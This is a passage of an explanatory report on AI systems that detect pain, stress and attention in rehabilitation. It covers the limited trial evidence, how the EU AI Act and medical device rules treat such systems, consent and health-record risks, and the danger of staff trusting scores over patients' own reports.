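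In an evaluation by the consultancy KPMG, 83% of respondents said that sharing results had prompted a change in treatment, according to PainChek. This is encouraging, but a change in treatment does not necessarily relieve pain, and the survey had no comparison group. Babicova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet measured clinical outcomes. That year, researchers registered a small randomised trial of usability and costs in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR, *A feasibility RCT to assess the usability of the PainChek app*, 2021), but no results appear to have been published.

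There is even less evidence for detecting attention and stress. The small 2025 trial of the on-screen tutor Flobi had no group working without the detector. The 2026 study of children training to walk in an exoskeleton recorded their heart signals but did not use them to change the therapy. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised patients to therapy with or without such a detector and compared their recovery.

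The trial would not be especially difficult to run. Both groups could use the same robot and coach, but one group would have the detectors switched on and the other would have a "this hurts" button instead. The ANI's record is a good reason to run the trial before buying anything, because that monitor had a plausible mechanism and a decade of use but made little difference to patients.

### Emotions and physical states under the EU AI Act

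The European Union's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as those that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data covers bodily characteristics in general, so it can include heartbeats as well as faces. The Act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its example of an excluded system is software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

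This distinction makes legal sense because it keeps safety and health monitoring out of rules aimed at software that infers emotions. It is scientifically awkward, though, because the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as a sensory and emotional experience. The preamble's objection to emotion recognition is also that expressions vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and grimaces of pain vary in much the same way.

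The Act names neither stress nor attention in those lists. The table gives what I think is the most likely reading.

| What the software infers | Likely treatment | Banned at work and in education? | Must the user be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or fatigue | Physical state | No | Not under the emotion rule |
| Where a person is looking | Observable movement | No | Not under the emotion rule |
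| Interest or boredom | Emotion | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes |
| Stress | Probably emotion | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes |

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices support this reading. They allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not an emotion recognition system that infers their interest and attention. They also treat general monitoring of employees' stress as prohibited. A developer would have a weak argument that an HRV detector reports only a bodily response once the coach tells a patient "you seem stressed".

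An ordinary clinic is not the patient's workplace or school, so the ban seldom affects patients there. But it is the therapist's workplace, so using a camera that also assessed the therapist's mood could break the law. Using such a system for therapy in a school or sheltered workshop requires the medical exception. The guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, so it can cover treatment but not general well-being.

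Where the ban does not apply, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, emotion recognition systems count as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. The dates have moved, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

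| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to inform falls on whoever uses the system, such as the clinic. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives a wearable that infers mood as an example from the Commission's final guidelines. The notice must come no later than the first exposure, and William Fry, another law firm, says it must be clear and accessible. In neurorehabilitation, a patient with visual neglect may never see a notice on the left of the screen, and one who has lost language after a stroke may not be able to read it. The European Commission also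 says developers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, which would cover an animated coach even if it detected only pain.

### Medical devices and the wellness label

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. The EU definition includes software intended to treat or monitor an illness, injury or disability, but excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. A program that guides breathing exercises for office workers can fall outside the medical device rules, but the same program becomes a medical device if its maker sells it to help stroke patients recover.

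Software that informs decisions about treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. That assessment also makes AI in the product high-risk under the AI Act. A pain detector that the emotion rules don't cover can therefore still be subject to the high-risk duties in 2028. Older class I software can stay on the market during a transition period, which may be why some pain software is still in that class. The rules may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and revise the list of product laws that the AI Act relies on.

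US law also excludes software from its definition of a medical device if the software encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA generally does not regulate low-risk wellness products, including those for managing stress. A stress reading in a relaxation app would usually qualify, but one that decides how hard a patient's weak arm must work would not, because it is part of treatment and a mistake could cause injury. Calling such a system "wellness" in a disclaimer would not change the purpose for which the company sells it.

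Presage Technologies (2026) announced in July that the FDA had cleared its software for measuring vital signs without contact, and that developers could use it for free. This may make camera-based pulse readings common in therapy products. Clearance for one purpose does not carry over to another, so a company that built a stress detector on these readings would still need evidence for the detector.

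### Consent and the health record

Some patients who might benefit most cannot consent to being filmed. In Sampson and colleagues' study, one of the 63 participants gave consent personally, relatives agreed for 56, and a senior member of staff agreed for six. The US study relied on legal representatives throughout. Consent on a patient's behalf is lawful and probably unavoidable when testing such tools, but a relative who agrees to the whole study cannot know how the patient will feel on a given day. Someone who keeps turning away from the camera may be refusing, and staff should consider that before they reposition the tablet.

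Agreeing to care also doesn't mean agreeing to everything a company might later do with the data. Hoti and colleagues obtained their 2.1 million records, with names removed, from PainChek under its service agreements with care providers. The providers have separate agreements with residents or their representatives. Removing names protects privacy reasonably well for checklist scores but poorly for video, because a face identifies the person. A therapy system could delete each frame after analysing it, but then nobody could check a disputed result.

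Software's inferences about a patient need to be handled as carefully as the video. European data protection law gives extra protection to health data, which can include inferences about a person's health. In *When healthcare AI infers distress, providers need rules* (Noimann-Zander, 2026), a technology company's founder proposes recording separately what the sensor measured, what the model inferred and what a clinician decided. For example, an entry might state that the patient's brow was lowered for six seconds, that version 2 of the software reported pain, and that the patient, when asked by the therapist, described stiffness. If the record kept only the word "pain", a doctor reading it a year later would mistake it for a clinical finding.

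An entry of "no pain" could do more damage, because an insurer might use it to dispute a workers' compensation claim. For example, a worker in rehabilitation for a shoulder injured on the job might rate the pain at 7 out of 10 while the system records no pain for most of the session. US health privacy rules let clinics disclose such records to the insurer to the extent that state law on those claims allows. A claims handler would see only a long list of readings that contradict the worker, although the log would be poor evidence because some people in pain show little on their faces.

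In the EU, an employer could not rely on the medical exception to collect stress readings for managing staff, and the AI Act classes software that sets prices or assesses risk in life and health insurance as high-risk. Neither rule stops a patient from handing over a record at an insurer's request. The simplest protection is for clinics not to store readings that nobody needs after the session.

### When the score competes with the patient

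The case for these tools is strongest for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Sampson and colleagues report that nearly half of hospital patients with dementia have moderate or severe impairment, and staff often miss their pain. Untreated pain can appear as agitation or aggression, which busy staff may treat with a sedative. A prompt to check for pain first could spare a patient the sedative, even if the prompt is often wrong. The University of Virginia project has a similar aim, but Cole reports that its software has not yet been tested clinically.

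The objection is that staff will also use a score meant for patients who cannot speak on patients who can. A score is quicker to get than an answer from someone who speaks slowly or with an accent, and it looks more objective. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) reports that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. A nurse in that position may find it safer to follow the score than to defend a patient's account that contradicts it.

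*Digital Pain Assessment* describes a version of the PainChek app in which patients rate their own pain from 0 to 10 if they can, and the face scan and checklist are used only for those who can't. This gives priority to the patient's own report, but someone still has to decide which patients are able to report their pain.

That decision can easily go against the patient. Sampson and colleagues write that self-report was not possible in their population, yet 24 of the 62 patients with a dementia rating had mild or very mild dementia. Most participants could not consent to research, but that requires understanding a study's purpose and risks, which is much harder than saying "yes" when asked whether a hip hurts. Staff should therefore ask about pain in simple words before every scan and record the answer above the score.
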